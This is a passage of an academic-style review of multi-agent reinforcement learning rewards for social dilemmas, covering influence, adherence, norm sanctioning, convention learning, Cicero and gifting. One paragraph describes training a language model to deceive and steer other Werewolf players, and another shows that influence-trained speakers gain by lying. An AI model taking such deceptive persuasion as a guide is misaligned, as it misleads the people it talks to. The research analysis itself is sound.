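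More generally, if k cooperates with a fixed probability p, its long-run average payoff against tit-for-tat is 1 + 3p − p², and its influence reward is the entropy of its own choice, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). With β = 0.146, the best p is about 0.999, so the harm is negligible. With β = 2.5, the best p is about two thirds. Both weights are within the range that Jaques and colleagues used, although their games have different payoffs and their agents choose steps and turns rather than whole strategies. The calculation shows only that the influence reward does not favor cooperation in itself, so if the reward helps in larger games, it must do so for some other reason.

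### Experiments in Cleanup and Harvest

Jaques and colleagues trained groups of five agents in Cleanup and Harvest with A3C, a standard policy-gradient method, and tested three versions of the influence reward. For each version, they randomly searched the learning settings, ran each setting with five random seeds and reported results for the best setting. They searched equally widely over the settings that the baselines shared with the influence agents.

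#### Visible actions

In the first version, one to four agents are influencers, which receive the influence reward, and the rest are the agents they can influence. Influencers choose their actions first, and the others see these actions even when the influencer is out of view. Computing the reward requires direct access to the other agents' policies during training, so someone has to control the whole group.

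One baseline was the standard A3C agent. The other baseline saw the influencers' actions but got no influence reward, which separates the effect of the reward from the effect of the extra information. Seeing the actions helped somewhat, and the influence reward eventually added a good deal more in both games. The best setting used one influencer in Cleanup and three in Harvest.

The researchers then watched recordings of high-scoring groups. In one Cleanup group, the single influencer moved only when going after an apple, while the other agents wandered as they waited for apples to grow. The others could therefore tell from its movements whether there were apples they could not see. When it set off toward an apple outside another agent's view, that agent changed its plans, and the influencer earned a large influence reward. When the influencer stood still, an agent cleaning the river could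 infer that no apples had grown yet.

Influence can also help by giving other agents a useful signal, which they learn to respond to under their own rewards. A cleaner who knows that the field is still empty has less reason to leave the river. But the signal doesn't reduce the temptation to let someone else clean. And the recording shows only one group, which the researchers picked because it did well.

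They also built a simple test world, Box Trapped, in which one agent is shut in a box and the other can either let it out or keep eating from an unlimited supply of apples. Standard agents never opened the box, while agents with the influence reward opened it in 88 per cent of episodes, usually within the first few steps. The most influential action in this world also helps the other agent, so a world in which one agent could shut another in would be a harder test.

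#### Messages

In the second version, each agent also sends a symbol from a small set at every step, and all the other agents receive it at the next step. The best settings used nine symbols in Cleanup and seven in Harvest. The symbols have no built-in meaning, and earlier studies had found that self-interested agents do not learn to use such a channel.

Each agent now has two policies. One moves the agent and fires its beams, and it learns from extrinsic reward alone. The other picks symbols and learns from αe + βc, where e is the extrinsic reward and c measures the effect of the last symbol on the other agents' actions. In the baseline, the symbol policy learned only from extrinsic reward. The influence agents learned faster than the baseline agents and had a higher collective return for most of training. In Cleanup, the best setting had α = 0, so the most successful symbol policy learned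 from influence alone.

Jaques and colleagues also measured what the symbols meant. Influence agents matched symbols to their own actions more consistently than baseline agents did. Listeners responded only occasionally, and a speaker's influence was above its own average in fewer than 10 per cent of steps. In those steps, the symbol was closely related to the listener's next action. Baseline agents showed almost no such relation at any time.

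#### A learned model of the other agents

The third version removes the need for access to other agents' policies. Each agent trains a second network to predict what the others will do next, given their last actions and its own view of the world. The agent then uses this network to predict what the others would have done if it had acted differently. Every agent can now influence every other, because an agent's action at one step affects what the others do at the next.

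An agent is rewarded only for influencing agents it can see, because bad predictions would make the reward noisy. The researchers acknowledge that this may encourage agents to stay close together. They mention a 2018 study by Guckelsberger and colleagues in which a video-game opponent, built to maximise its effect on the player's next state, mostly stayed near the player.

The baseline had the same prediction network but no influence reward. Learning to predict other agents was enough to improve on the standard agent, and adding the influence reward improved the result further.

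#### The scores

The supplement to the paper gives the collective return at the end of training:

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agents (A3C) | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion (Hughes and colleagues) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, visible actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence, messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, model of other agents | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat the standard agents in both games. Compared with inequity aversion, the first two do better in Harvest and worse in Cleanup, and the third does the reverse. The paper's general claim to have surpassed the earlier results is therefore true only if one picks a different version for each game. The table also omits the baselines that had the same extra information as the influence agents, which are needed to show what the reward itself contributes.

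Harvest scores can be misleading because the collective return goes up if one agent never learns to pick apples, which leaves one fewer agent to strip the patches. Jaques and colleagues discarded those runs, as Hughes and colleagues had done. They also multiplied each group's return by a measure of how equally the agents shared it, and the influence agents still scored higher than their baselines. The advantage also held when they averaged over the five best settings instead of using only the best one.

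For comparison, some agents were trained on their own reward plus a fraction of everyone else's. They earned a higher collective return than standard agents, but their individual returns were very unequal. In Cleanup, at least one agent earned nothing in every solution worth more than 20 points.

### Does influence through messages have to be benign?

Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that "it may be possible to influence another agent in a non-cooperative way", and that the result may depend on the game and on how one balances the two rewards. But they argue that influence through messages does not have this problem. A listener can ignore a message, and its actions are trained only on extrinsic reward, so it will change its behaviour only if the message helps it get more of that reward.

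The evidence is that, across 100 combinations of settings and seeds, agents influenced more by messages also earned more extrinsic reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This fits the argument but does not establish it, because some settings make agents learn better in general, and such agents could both respond more to messages and collect more apples without the first causing the second. The correlation in Harvest is also fairly weak.

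A bigger difficulty is that the argument concerns the listener's reward, while a social dilemma concerns the group's outcome. In Harvest, a message that leads a listener to the last apples in a patch helps the listener but ruins the patch for everyone. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, no message can make a self-interested listener cooperate, since defecting earns a higher reward whatever the speaker does. Messages can help such agents when they lack information, but not when they already have it and still prefer to defect.

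The argument also doesn't guarantee honesty. The researchers say that a speaker gains nothing by lying when the same agents meet repeatedly, because it would lose influence over time, but that this may not hold in one-shot encounters. Even when the agents meet repeatedly, though, a speaker can lie sometimes and keep its influence. Suppose a field has apples in 40 per cent of rounds and only the speaker can see the field. A listener who walks there gains 1 if there are apples and loses 1 if there are none.

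An honest speaker signals "go" in 40 per cent of rounds. The listener obeys, and the speaker's influence reward averages 0.673 nats. If the speaker also signals "go" in one sixth of the rounds without apples, it signals "go" in half of all rounds, and its influence reward rises to 0.693 nats. The listener should still obey, because four in five "go" signals are true, but its average gain drops from 0.4 to 0.3 per round. A speaker trained on influence alone, like those in the best Cleanup setting, therefore has a slight incentive to lie in this example.

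Some researchers now reward misleading messages on purpose. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) includes an objective that rewards a language model when its public messages move the other players toward an intended outcome. In Werewolf, a game in which hidden wolves try to avoid being voted out, a model on the good side scores when others follow it in voting against a wolf, and a model playing a wolf scores when good players start to suspect one another. Unlike the KL formula, this objective specifies a direction of influence. Players are also free to ignore what they hear, but that protects them only as far as they can judge the messages, and they can't easily tell which speakers want to help them.

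So the argument supports only a weaker conclusion, that listeners who have learned well should on average be no worse off with messages than without them. The messages may still be dishonest, and they may not benefit anyone else.

### Attempts to repeat the results

Later attempts to use the influence reward in these games have been discouraging, though none closely repeats the original experiment.

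Heemskerk's master's thesis at Utrecht University, *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2020), combined curiosity with influence-type rewards in Cleanup and Harvest. Heemskerk found no conclusive evidence that any intrinsic reward changed the outcome significantly. The experiments used PPO, a different policy-gradient method, which failed altogether in Harvest, and Heemskerk did not tune the settings. Jaques and colleagues had tuned theirs extensively, so the two results are compatible. They suggest that the reward cannot be relied on to work with every learner.

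The public code does not settle the matter either. Eugene Vinitsky and Natasha Jaques first developed the code, which includes the version with a learned model of other agents. The documentation in GitHub user timf34's copy, *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*, presents learning curves only for untuned PPO. It describes A3C, the method used for the published scores, as "untested" in this code.

*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) proposes a rival method, in which agents give each other rewards, and uses the influence reward as one of its baselines, with five training runs per game. In the Coin Game and Cleanup, both influence agents and agents with no added reward "hardly improve the collective return". Influence agents also did no better than the new method in a stag hunt and a game about clearing snowdrifts, both of which have a milder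 conflict of interest.

That paper uses a different version of Cleanup from Jaques and colleagues, with four agents on an 8 by 8 grid who clean by walking onto the waste instead of firing a beam at it. On such a small map, an agent may have little to tell the others about apples they can't see, which would remove the main benefit seen in the original recordings. Researchers also have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method. Still, the influence reward beat standard agents in the original Cleanup but not in this one, so its success seems to depend on details of the game or the training.

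### Successors that say what the influence is for

Most later versions add what the original formula lacks, a measure of whether the influence does any good.

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, object that KL divergence measures how much a partner's behaviour changes but not how it changes, so an agent can't use it to steer a partner toward better outcomes. They instead measure one agent's influence on another as the second agent's expected return given the first agent's action, minus its expected return averaged over the first agent's usual choices.

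An agent called a Reciprocator keeps a running balance that goes up when its partner helps it and down when it helps its partner. At each step, the Reciprocator gets an intrinsic reward equal to the previous balance multiplied by its current influence on the partner. It therefore gets more reward for helping the partner when the balance is positive and for harming the partner when the balance is negative.

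In the 5, 3, 1, 0 dilemma, suppose only immediate payoffs count and each player has been cooperating half the time. The Reciprocator defects and the partner cooperates. The Reciprocator gets 5 instead of the expected 3, so the partner's influence on it is +2. The partner gets 0 instead of the expected 1.5, so the Reciprocator's influence on the partner is −1.5. The balance becomes 2 + 1.5 = 3.5. If the partner cooperates again in the next round, the Reciprocator gets an extra 3.5 × 1.5 = 5.25 for cooperating and loses 5.25 for defecting. This easily outweighs the 2 points it could gain by defecting. If the partner had exploited the Reciprocator instead, the balance would be −3.5 and the extra reward would favor defecting.

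The result resembles tit-for-tat, but it works in games where no single action counts as cooperating. Zhou and colleagues report that Reciprocators led purely self-interested naive learners to behave in mutually beneficial ways in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. As with the single envious agent in Harvest, the naive partner still learns from the original rewards, so Khan and colleagues' objection applies less strongly here. The method assumes that agents see the full state and each other's rewards, an assumption the original influence reward was meant to avoid.

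Other successors are for teams that share a goal. *MAGIC* (2026) uses a learned world model to predict, several steps ahead, how an agent's action changes its teammates' future states compared with alternative actions. A second term filters this effect by whether the action was good for the team's extrinsic return. Agents use the added reward only in training. *CARGO* (2026), a similar method for cooperative driving, measures an agent's influence on a teammate's next action. It multiplies that influence by the action's value to the team, so an agent earns nothing for provoking a useless manoeuvre.

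These additions solve the problem of aimless influence by taking the team's return into account. Members of a team already aim to maximize that return, but agents in a social dilemma have different goals. Rewarding them for what is good for the group would be a version of the prosocial reward and would leave them just as open to exploitation.

Two 2025 papers reward agents for influencing something other than returns. In *PIMAEX*, Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues (2025) combine influence with curiosity, so that agents gain from leading one another to unfamiliar states. This helps a group explore, but the group may explore bad outcomes as thoroughly as good ones. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards agents for jointly and persistently changing the same features of the world. In a box-pushing task where the agents' interests coincided, rewarding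 influence over all features led them to spend too much of their influence on one another's positions and too little on moving the boxes to finish the task.

### Empowerment

Jaques and colleagues describe their reward as a social form of empowerment, an older idea from the study of intrinsic motivation. An agent's empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between its actions and what it later observes. It measures how much control the agent could have over its future, whether or not it uses that control. The influence reward depends on how the agent actually behaves. An agent that always takes the same action can have high empowerment but earns no influence reward.

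Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* that an agent receives the influence reward for affecting others "regardless of whether this benefits itself or its targets". The agents in their paper instead seek control over their own futures and treat other agents' actions as noise that reduces that control. An agent can also be set to maximise a particular other agent's empowerment, and they call this altruistic.

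In one experiment, an elastic band linked the tips of two pendulums, and each agent turned its own pendulum without any extrinsic reward. When both agents maximised their own empowerment and one was much stronger, the stronger one swung upright and held the other down. When they were about equally strong, both could get upright together, although each generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent would. When one agent maximised the other's empowerment instead, the other got upright in many cases where it was too weak to do so alone.

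A second experiment used a simulated flock of 125 agents that tend to align with their neighbours. Without empowerment, they all ended up heading the same way and lost individual control over their direction. With empowerment, they split into two streams moving in opposite directions.

So seeking control over one's own future can lead to cooperation or domination, depending on which agent is stronger. Like the influence reward, this objective favors neither. The altruistic version favors cooperation, but someone has to choose whom each agent should help. None of these experiments tests a social dilemma with payoffs, so they do not show that empowerment would do better than influence in Cleanup or Harvest.

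### What the influence reward changes

All the versions that Jaques and colleagues tested leave the physical rules and extrinsic rewards of Cleanup and Harvest unchanged. They first change the objective of the agents that receive c. Because c depends on an agent's action and on the other agents' current policies, it does not have the potential-based form that would guarantee the same equilibria. It does alter the equilibria in the tit-for-tat calculation above, where any positive β makes occasional defection worthwhile for a player who would otherwise cooperate forever.

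The number of agents with a new objective varies. When actions are visible, the influencers have one, and the others can keep learning from extrinsic reward alone. In the best Harvest setting, two of the five agents kept their original objective. In the best Cleanup setting, however, the researchers also rewarded agents for being influenced. With a learned model of others, every agent has the added reward.

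In the message version, the policies that decide whether to clean or eat learn from the original rewards, and the influence reward trains only the choice of symbols. The agents still have the same incentive to free-ride, so any improvement has to come from better information. But this version also gives every agent a new action, sending a symbol, and a new observation, the symbols the others send.

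Observations also change in the other two versions, because agents see what others have done even when those others are out of view. With visible actions, influencers also move first, whereas in the original games everyone moves at once. Baselines with the same extra information show that some of the improvement over standard agents comes from these changes and would remain if β were zero.

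## Adherence rewards and social conventions

An influence reward goes to the agent that others respond to. In *Adherence Improves Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Yuan and colleagues (2022) instead reward the agent that responds, and they call this responsiveness adherence. One of their criticisms of the influence reward is that it leaves some agents constantly exploited.

### Rewarding the agent that responds

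Agent j adheres to agent k to the extent that j would act differently if k had acted differently. Yuan and colleagues measure this with the same KL divergence as in the influence formula, which compares j's policy given k's action with j's average policy. Agent j's adherence reward c is the sum of these divergences over the other agents. Agent j adds c to its extrinsic reward e with the same kind of weights.

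The table compares this with the version of the influence reward that uses a learned model of other agents.

| | Influence reward | Adherence reward |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | How far k's action shifts j's policy | The same |
| Who receives it | k | j |
| Sum over | The agents that k influences | The agents that j responds to |
| Who computes it | k, with its own model of j | k, which then sends the value to j |
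| When it applies | k can see j | k can see j |
| Total reward | αe + βc | αe + βc |

Despite its name, the adherence reward does not measure whether j imitates k. Suppose k picks its moves in the repeated prisoner's dilemma at random with equal odds. If j plays tit-for-tat, copying k's last move, it gets an adherence reward of 0.693 nats per round. It gets the same reward if it always does the opposite of k's last move, and none if it always cooperates or always defects.

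The reward can therefore make it worthwhile to respond to a partner's moves even when they carry no information. Against this random partner, a player averages 3 per round by always defecting and 2.25 by either copying or reversing the partner's moves. With α = 1 and β above about 1.1, both responsive strategies have a higher total reward than always defecting.

If k's behaviour is fully predictable, j's adherence reward is zero whatever j does, because only k's actual action has any weight in the average. So if all the other agents follow deterministic policies, the reward gives an agent no new reason to deviate. Every equilibrium of the original game in deterministic policies is still an equilibrium, including mutual defection. The influence reward differs here because an influencer can raise its own reward by becoming less predictable. Since learning agents act partly at random, adherence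 can affect which equilibrium they reach, but it doesn't make defection unstable.

It is also less clear how an agent learns to adhere than how it learns to influence. An influencer's reward depends on which action it picks, so a policy gradient can make the more influential actions more likely. Agent j's adherence reward depends on k's action and on j's action probabilities, but it is the same whichever action j then takes, so the policy gradient can't use it to favor one action over another at that step. Agent j can instead learn to get into situations where it reacts strongly to others, or to stay where others can see it. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may encourage agents to stay close together, and they defend this by arguing that people also seek company.

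### The scores

Yuan and colleagues trained agents in Cleanup and Harvest with both A3C and PPO. Their scores count only extrinsic reward. In Cleanup, the collective return of plain A3C agents settled near 20, while those with the adherence reward reached about 140. Plain PPO agents improved slowly, while those with the adherence reward reached about 400. In Harvest, the adherence reward raised the collective return of A3C agents from about 400 to about 800 without making its division among them less equal.

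PPO did badly in Harvest with or without the adherence reward. Returns rose at first, then fell after about 5 million steps as the agents got better at picking apples and stripped the patches faster than they could regrow. The adherence reward slowed the decline but did not prevent it.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the adherence reward. The baseline agents had no network for predicting what others would do, and Jaques and colleagues had found that learning to predict this improves results even without an influence reward. Yuan and colleagues report no results for agents with the network but without the adherence reward. They also did not run the influence reward as a baseline, so they have no direct evidence that adherence protects agents from exploitation better than influence does. The influence scores published by Jaques and colleagues are a poor substitute, because standard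 A3C agents scored 89 in Cleanup in that study and only 20 in Yuan and colleagues' study.

The formula for the adherence reward does not refer to cleaning, so an agent that responds to others by rushing to the apples earns the same adherence reward as one that responds by going to the river. Yuan and colleagues explain the improvement in Cleanup by saying that agents give up apples for a while and clean the river to earn this reward. That explanation would need some further link between responding and cleaning, which the experiments do not test for.

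### What is hand-crafted

Like Khan and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues object to hand-crafting. They criticise prosocial agents for relying on environment-specific rewards. Their own reward is more general and has no terms for apples, waste or patches, but they still chose by hand the assumption that responsiveness leads to cooperation, the divergence that measures responsiveness, the weights α and β, and the rule about which agents count. They also changed every agent's objective and gave each agent all the others' last actions as input.

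A later algorithm called Admission relies much more on hand-crafting. *Admission-Based Reinforcement-Learning Algorithm in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) defines for each game what counts as a contribution to the group. In Cleanup it is cleaning, and in Harvest it is not collecting apples. An agent's Admission reward at each step is

u = ζ · [(ε + ē)/(ε + eᵢ)]² · r

where r is its extrinsic reward at that step, eᵢ is its recent total, ē is the average recent total, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The factor ζ is 1 if the group's recent contributions, multiplied by a weight chosen for the game, at least match its recent rewards. Otherwise ζ is 0 and nobody gets credit for eating. When ζ is 1, an agent with twice the average recent total gets about a quarter of the usual credit for an apple, and an agent with half the average gets about four times as much.

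Each agent also has several ways of behaving, called low-level policies, and a high-level policy that chooses among them at every step. One low-level policy learns from extrinsic reward, another learns directly from contributing, and the rest learn to behave in ways that are easy to tell apart. The high-level policy learns from u.

With Admission, the collective return in Cleanup rose from about 20 to about 350 for A3C and from about 50 to about 400 for PPO. In Harvest, it rose from about 400 to about 700 for A3C. PPO agents reached about 600 with Admission, but again it only slowed the later decline.

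Khan and colleagues' objection applies more strongly to Admission than to adherence. A low-level policy that learns from contributing is much like an agent with a cooperation bonus, and in Cleanup every agent has one. The researchers also labeled which behavior counts as cooperation, and a sequential social dilemma normally has no such label.

### Conventions without any added reward

A convention, such as driving on the right, is one of several workable patterns of joint behaviour that each participant follows because the others do. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) asked whether agents can learn conventions by trial and error. "Model-free" means that the agents learn from past rewards which actions tend to do well, without planning ahead.

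The game, Allelopathic Harvest, has 24 players and 685 berry plants, 137 of each of five colours at the start of an episode. Players can eat ripe berries or use a beam to change the colour of unripe ones. Berries ripen faster when more plants share their colour, and the rate climbs more steeply as the colour spreads. Everyone therefore gets the most berries when the whole field is one colour, but players have different favourite colours. A berry of a player's favourite colour is worth 2 and any other berry is worth 1, so each group of players with the same favourite would like the field to be that colour.

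Köster and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that a field of any single colour is a Nash equilibrium, even for players who prefer another colour, because one player can recolour only a small part of the field. Suppose, for illustration, that a colour's yield equals the cube of its share. A player who recolours a tenth of the field reduces the dominant colour's yield from 1 to 0.729 and gets a yield of only 0.001 in the new colour. To gain from this, the player would have to value its favourite berries more than 271 times as much as the others. In most of the experiments, the ratio was 2.

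When episodes started with a single colour, players with different tastes learned to leave the field as it was and did not fire at each other. Players rarely got the field close to a single colour when episodes started with all five.

#### Free-riding and getting started

Even when all 24 players had the same favourite colour, they stopped planting once the leading colour covered about 58 per cent of the field. Beyond that point, each player did better by eating and leaving the planting to others, because planting takes time away from eating and everybody shares the benefit. This free-rider problem is the game's social dilemma, and no convention removed it.

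When players' tastes differ, planting one colour may also be wasted effort until enough players support it, because others change the berries to another colour. Four groups of six players, each group with a different taste, competed to replant the field, fired at each other more and ate less than players who all had the same taste.

When the largest group was below a certain size, players contributed very little to the leading colour. Above that size, their contributions could rise quickly to the level where free-riding became the main obstacle. However, some populations with a large group still failed to settle on a colour.

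A group's favourite colour could spread even if the group was not a majority. In longer training runs with groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4, every group planted its own favourite colour at first. The blue group and then the yellow group later switched to red, the largest group's favourite, and the total amount of planting fell.

#### Strong preferences and bright colours

A small group could sometimes prevail over a larger one if its reward was high enough. Köster and colleagues matched 16 players who got a reward of 2 for their favourite berry against 8 players whose reward for theirs varied from run to run. When the smaller group's reward was very high, it shifted the field towards its own colour.

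They also expected a few enthusiasts to help a group by making the first move. To test this, they compared groups of eight in which every player got a reward of 3 for its favourite with a group of eight whose rewards ranged from 2 to 5 but also averaged 3. The groups with equal rewards generally did better.

In a test with four groups of equal size, the researchers made one colour brighter than the others by raising the sum of its red, green and blue values from 200 to 450, and that colour became the convention. They attribute this to the way the agents' neural networks add up visual input. Agents can thus settle on a convention for reasons unrelated to its value to them.

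The agents were slow to change conventions. In one experiment, the mix of tastes varied from episode to episode, so the agents would have done better by supporting a different colour each time. They did not learn to do this, and instead followed the convention that suited the usual mix.

#### Does the objection fit?

Köster and colleagues did not add any reward for conforming, influencing others or helping the group. Each agent maximised its own discounted reward from the game (γ = 0.99), and the agents' differing tastes were part of the game's reward functions. Training also included a small term that favours varied actions, which is common in policy-gradient methods, and a prediction task that helped the network process its observations. The term for varied actions slightly changes what the algorithm optimises, but neither addition favours cooperation or any particular convention.

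The criticism that a method changes the agents' objectives therefore does not apply to this study in the way it applies to the influence and adherence rewards, although Khan and colleagues cite all three together. The study is still weak evidence that conventions can solve social dilemmas, because the agents kept free-riding even though their conventions helped them coordinate.

### Rewarding agents for enforcing norms

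Some conventions last because people punish those who break them. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, reward agents for punishing what the rest of the group punishes. They have in mind settings such as roads shared by cars from competing companies. The companies would not want to publish their cars' reward functions, but everyone nearby can hear when one car punishes another by honking.

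Their method has three parts:

1. Whenever one agent has another within range of its beam, all agents receive a record of what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire counts as approval.
2. Each agent uses these records to train a classifier, a network that predicts from an agent's view whether the group would disapprove.
3. An agent that fires gets a reward of α if its own classifier puts the probability of disapproval at one half or more, and a penalty of β if not. It gets neither for holding fire.

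Nobody specifies in advance which behaviour is wrong. Agents fire more or less at random early in training, the classifiers pick up any weak pattern in the firing, and the reward strengthens that pattern. Agents get no added reward for obeying a norm, but they learn to obey it to avoid being hit. The first hit freezes an agent for 25 steps, and a second hit soon afterwards removes it for another 25 and takes away 10 points.

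Vinitsky and colleagues used versions of Allelopathic Harvest and Cleanup. Their Allelopathic Harvest had three colours, and half the agents preferred red, half preferred green and nobody preferred blue. Their Cleanup had two kinds of waste, and apples grew faster the more one kind outnumbered the other. If agents clean both kinds equally, no apples grow, so they have to agree on which kind to clean as well as do the work. In both games an agent's colour shows what it has recently planted or cleaned, and free riders are typically grey.

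In 20 runs of the berry game and 10 runs of the Cleanup game, the new agents earned a higher collective return on average than standard A3C agents. These returns include losses from punishment and exclude the added reward. In the berry game, the leading colour covered more than half of the field on average. Total firing of the beam did not change noticeably in the berry game and increased in the Cleanup game, so the agents gained by using the beam differently rather than less.

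Firing mainly at agents that break a convention can help keep it in place, but agents also fire to drive competitors away from berries, which can get in the way of a convention. This could explain the apparent conflict with the 2020 study, in which conventions took hold more thoroughly when Köster and colleagues switched the beam off.

The method is sensitive to some details. Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the classifiers after 50 million steps. When training continued, the collective return rose sharply and then fell, possibly because agents stop misbehaving, so the classifier no longer receives examples of misbehaviour and loses the ability to recognise it. Agents that learned only from punishments they saw themselves did better than standard agents but worse than agents with public records. Setting both α and β to 0.9, less than the value of one apple, reduced the return slightly.

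Agents could also adopt bad norms. Some groups in the berry game settled on blue, which no agent preferred. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that in some games their agents might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

#### Which dilemma the reward removes

Punishing free riders is itself a social dilemma, because the punisher gives up a step it could have used to collect food, while the whole group benefits if free riders change their behavior. The added reward removes this second dilemma by changing the agents' objectives so that punishing is worthwhile for the punisher. The method also changes what agents observe, because they receive the public record and their classifier's prediction.

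The added reward does not apply directly to the decision to plant, clean or free-ride, and the beam that agents use to punish free-riding is part of the game. An agent that someone else had trained on extrinsic reward alone would therefore also have a reason to obey the norm. But it would have no comparable reason to enforce it, and if every owner trained an agent like that, the norm might never form. The objection applies mainly to the enforcers, as it does with the envious agents in Harvest.

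### Copying an existing convention

An agent that joins an existing group has the different problem of finding out which convention the group follows. An agent trained only with copies of itself in a simulation may learn to drive on the left and then have to join traffic that drives on the right.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, give the agent a small sample of the group's behaviour, made up of states and the actions that members of the group took in them. During training in the simulation, each agent i maximises

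(expected return) + λ · Σ log πᵢ(a | s)

where πᵢ(a | s) is the probability that its policy gives to action a in state s, and the sum covers the recorded actions of the player in its role. The second term is larger the more probable the policy makes those actions, and λ sets its weight.

Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that this differs from reward shaping. An agent cannot increase the second term by visiting particular states, because the sum covers the same recorded states wherever the agent goes. But the term can create new equilibria. In their example, five agents each choose A or B and get a reward equal to the number of others who chose the same. In equilibrium, either all choose A or all choose B. If the data force one agent to choose A, there is a new equilibrium in which the other four choose B.

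A designer can rule this out by lowering λ to zero during training, so that the agents finish by learning from the original game alone, or by using the data only to set the agents' starting policies. Lerer and Peysakhovich analyse the second method for games in which a convention becomes more attractive the more closely one's partner follows it. They prove that, if learning always converges, starting from the data never reduces the range of initial policies that lead to the group's convention, and that suitable data widen it.

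In their experiments they kept λ at 1 and saw no sign of harmful new equilibria. In the first, a traffic game, ten agents each got 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 5 for colliding with another agent. Across 20 separate training runs, agents learned to keep either left or right, and agents trained with one convention did badly in groups that used the other. Twenty recorded actions, two per agent, were enough to guide a newcomer to the side its new group used. Imitating those actions without reinforcement learning did not produce a competent driver.

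In the second experiment, a speaker used one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to go to. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol, so pairs that had trained separately did not understand each other. A speaker could learn the existing language by imitation alone, but a listener needed the combined objective because it also had to learn how to move.

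The third experiment was a Stag Hunt on a grid, where a plant was worth 1 and a stag was worth 5 to each player if both stepped on it together. Ordinary learners never settled on hunting together. To get a partner that hunted, Lerer and Peysakhovich trained one in a version where plants were worth nothing and hunting alone earned 0.1. They then trained a newcomer with recordings of hunters and the original payoffs, which already made hunting worthwhile with a partner that hunted. With a moderate amount of data, the newcomer often learned to hunt too.

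#### Why copying is not enough in a dilemma

In these three games, nobody gains by abandoning a good convention once others follow it. Lerer and Peysakhovich leave games with partly conflicting interests to future work.

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player has a single recorded example of cooperation and λ is 1. If the players cooperate with probabilities p and q, the slope of player 1's objective in p is 1/p − (1 + q). Two such learners end up cooperating about 62 per cent of the time. As λ falls to zero, so does their rate of cooperation, just as it does when a designer fades out a cooperation bonus. In the repeated dilemma with γ above two thirds, however, recordings of tit-for-tat could lead learners to an equilibrium they would have no reason to leave when λ reaches zero.

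### Staying close to human play in Diplomacy

Cicero, the program by Bakhtin and colleagues that Khan and colleagues cite alongside the influence reward, uses human play as a guide during the game itself as well as in training. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. Cicero negotiates with a language model and plans its moves with a separate algorithm. For each player i, this algorithm looks for a policy πᵢ that does well on

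uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ · KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

where uᵢ is the player's expected result given the other players' policies π₋ᵢ. The policy τᵢ comes from a network trained to imitate human players and predicts what a person would do in the same position. The penalty grows as πᵢ moves away from human play. With a very large λ, the planner simply imitates people, and with λ = 0 it considers only the expected result.

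The influence reward and Cicero's planner both use a KL divergence, but the planner uses it to compare a policy with human behaviour, and no term in its objective rewards a player for changing what others do. When Cicero influences people in negotiation, it does so to get a better result in the game. It is therefore closer to observationally augmented self-play than to the influence reward.

A penalty of this kind changes the players' objectives. Suppose people cooperate 80 per cent of the time in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and both players use the formula with τ set to that rate. In equilibrium, the players cooperate about 77 per cent of the time with λ = 10, about 48 per cent with λ = 1, and almost never with λ = 0.1. The cooperation comes entirely from the human data, and if people mostly defected, the penalty would pull the players towards defecting.

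Human play has a different role for Cicero because its opponents are people. If a planner models everyone as playing in some inhuman but equally stable way, it will mispredict its opponents' moves, and its own moves may make no sense to potential allies. Bakhtin and colleagues tested Cicero in 40 games of an anonymous online league, using the game's ordinary scoring. It scored more than twice the human players' average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game.

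Cicero therefore did well under the original payoffs, against opponents who kept their original objectives and were free to exploit it. But Diplomacy players compete for a fixed number of supply centres, so unlike agents in Cleanup or Harvest, they cannot all gain by cooperating. Cicero's success is evidence that staying close to human play helps an agent deal with people, but only weak evidence that it would stop a group of learning agents from defecting.

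## Gifts of reward between agents

Influence and adherence rewards come from a formula that a researcher writes into the training program. With gifting, another agent decides whether to give the extra reward. *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) introduced this approach, and Khan and colleagues list it among the methods that change the game.

### Peer rewarding and three ways to pay for it

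In a standard Markov game, the reward functions are part of the environment and agents cannot change them. Lupu and Precup drop this restriction and call the result peer rewarding. At each step, an agent receives its extrinsic reward plus any peer reward, which depends on other agents' deliberate actions. A gift is the simplest kind of peer reward because it is the direct and immediate effect of another agent's action. Giving is an additional action, and agents learn for themselves when, if ever, to use it.

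The extra action makes this a modified game in the strict sense. Whether it weakens the conflict between private and collective interest depends largely on where the gifted reward comes from. Lupu and Precup tested three schemes, each with gifts worth 1.

| Scheme | Cost to the giver | Limit per episode | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | 1 per gift | None | Unchanged |
| Fixed budget | None | 40 gifts | Rises with every gift |
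| Replenishable budget | None | One gift for every two apples collected | Rises with every gift |

Zero-sum gifts resemble ordinary payments between people. Lupu and Precup compare the fixed budget to a government subsidy that encourages companies to behave in a certain way. An agent cannot keep its budget for itself. Gifts from others do not refill a replenishable budget, which prevents two agents from passing the same reward back and forth endlessly.

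### Gifting in Harvest

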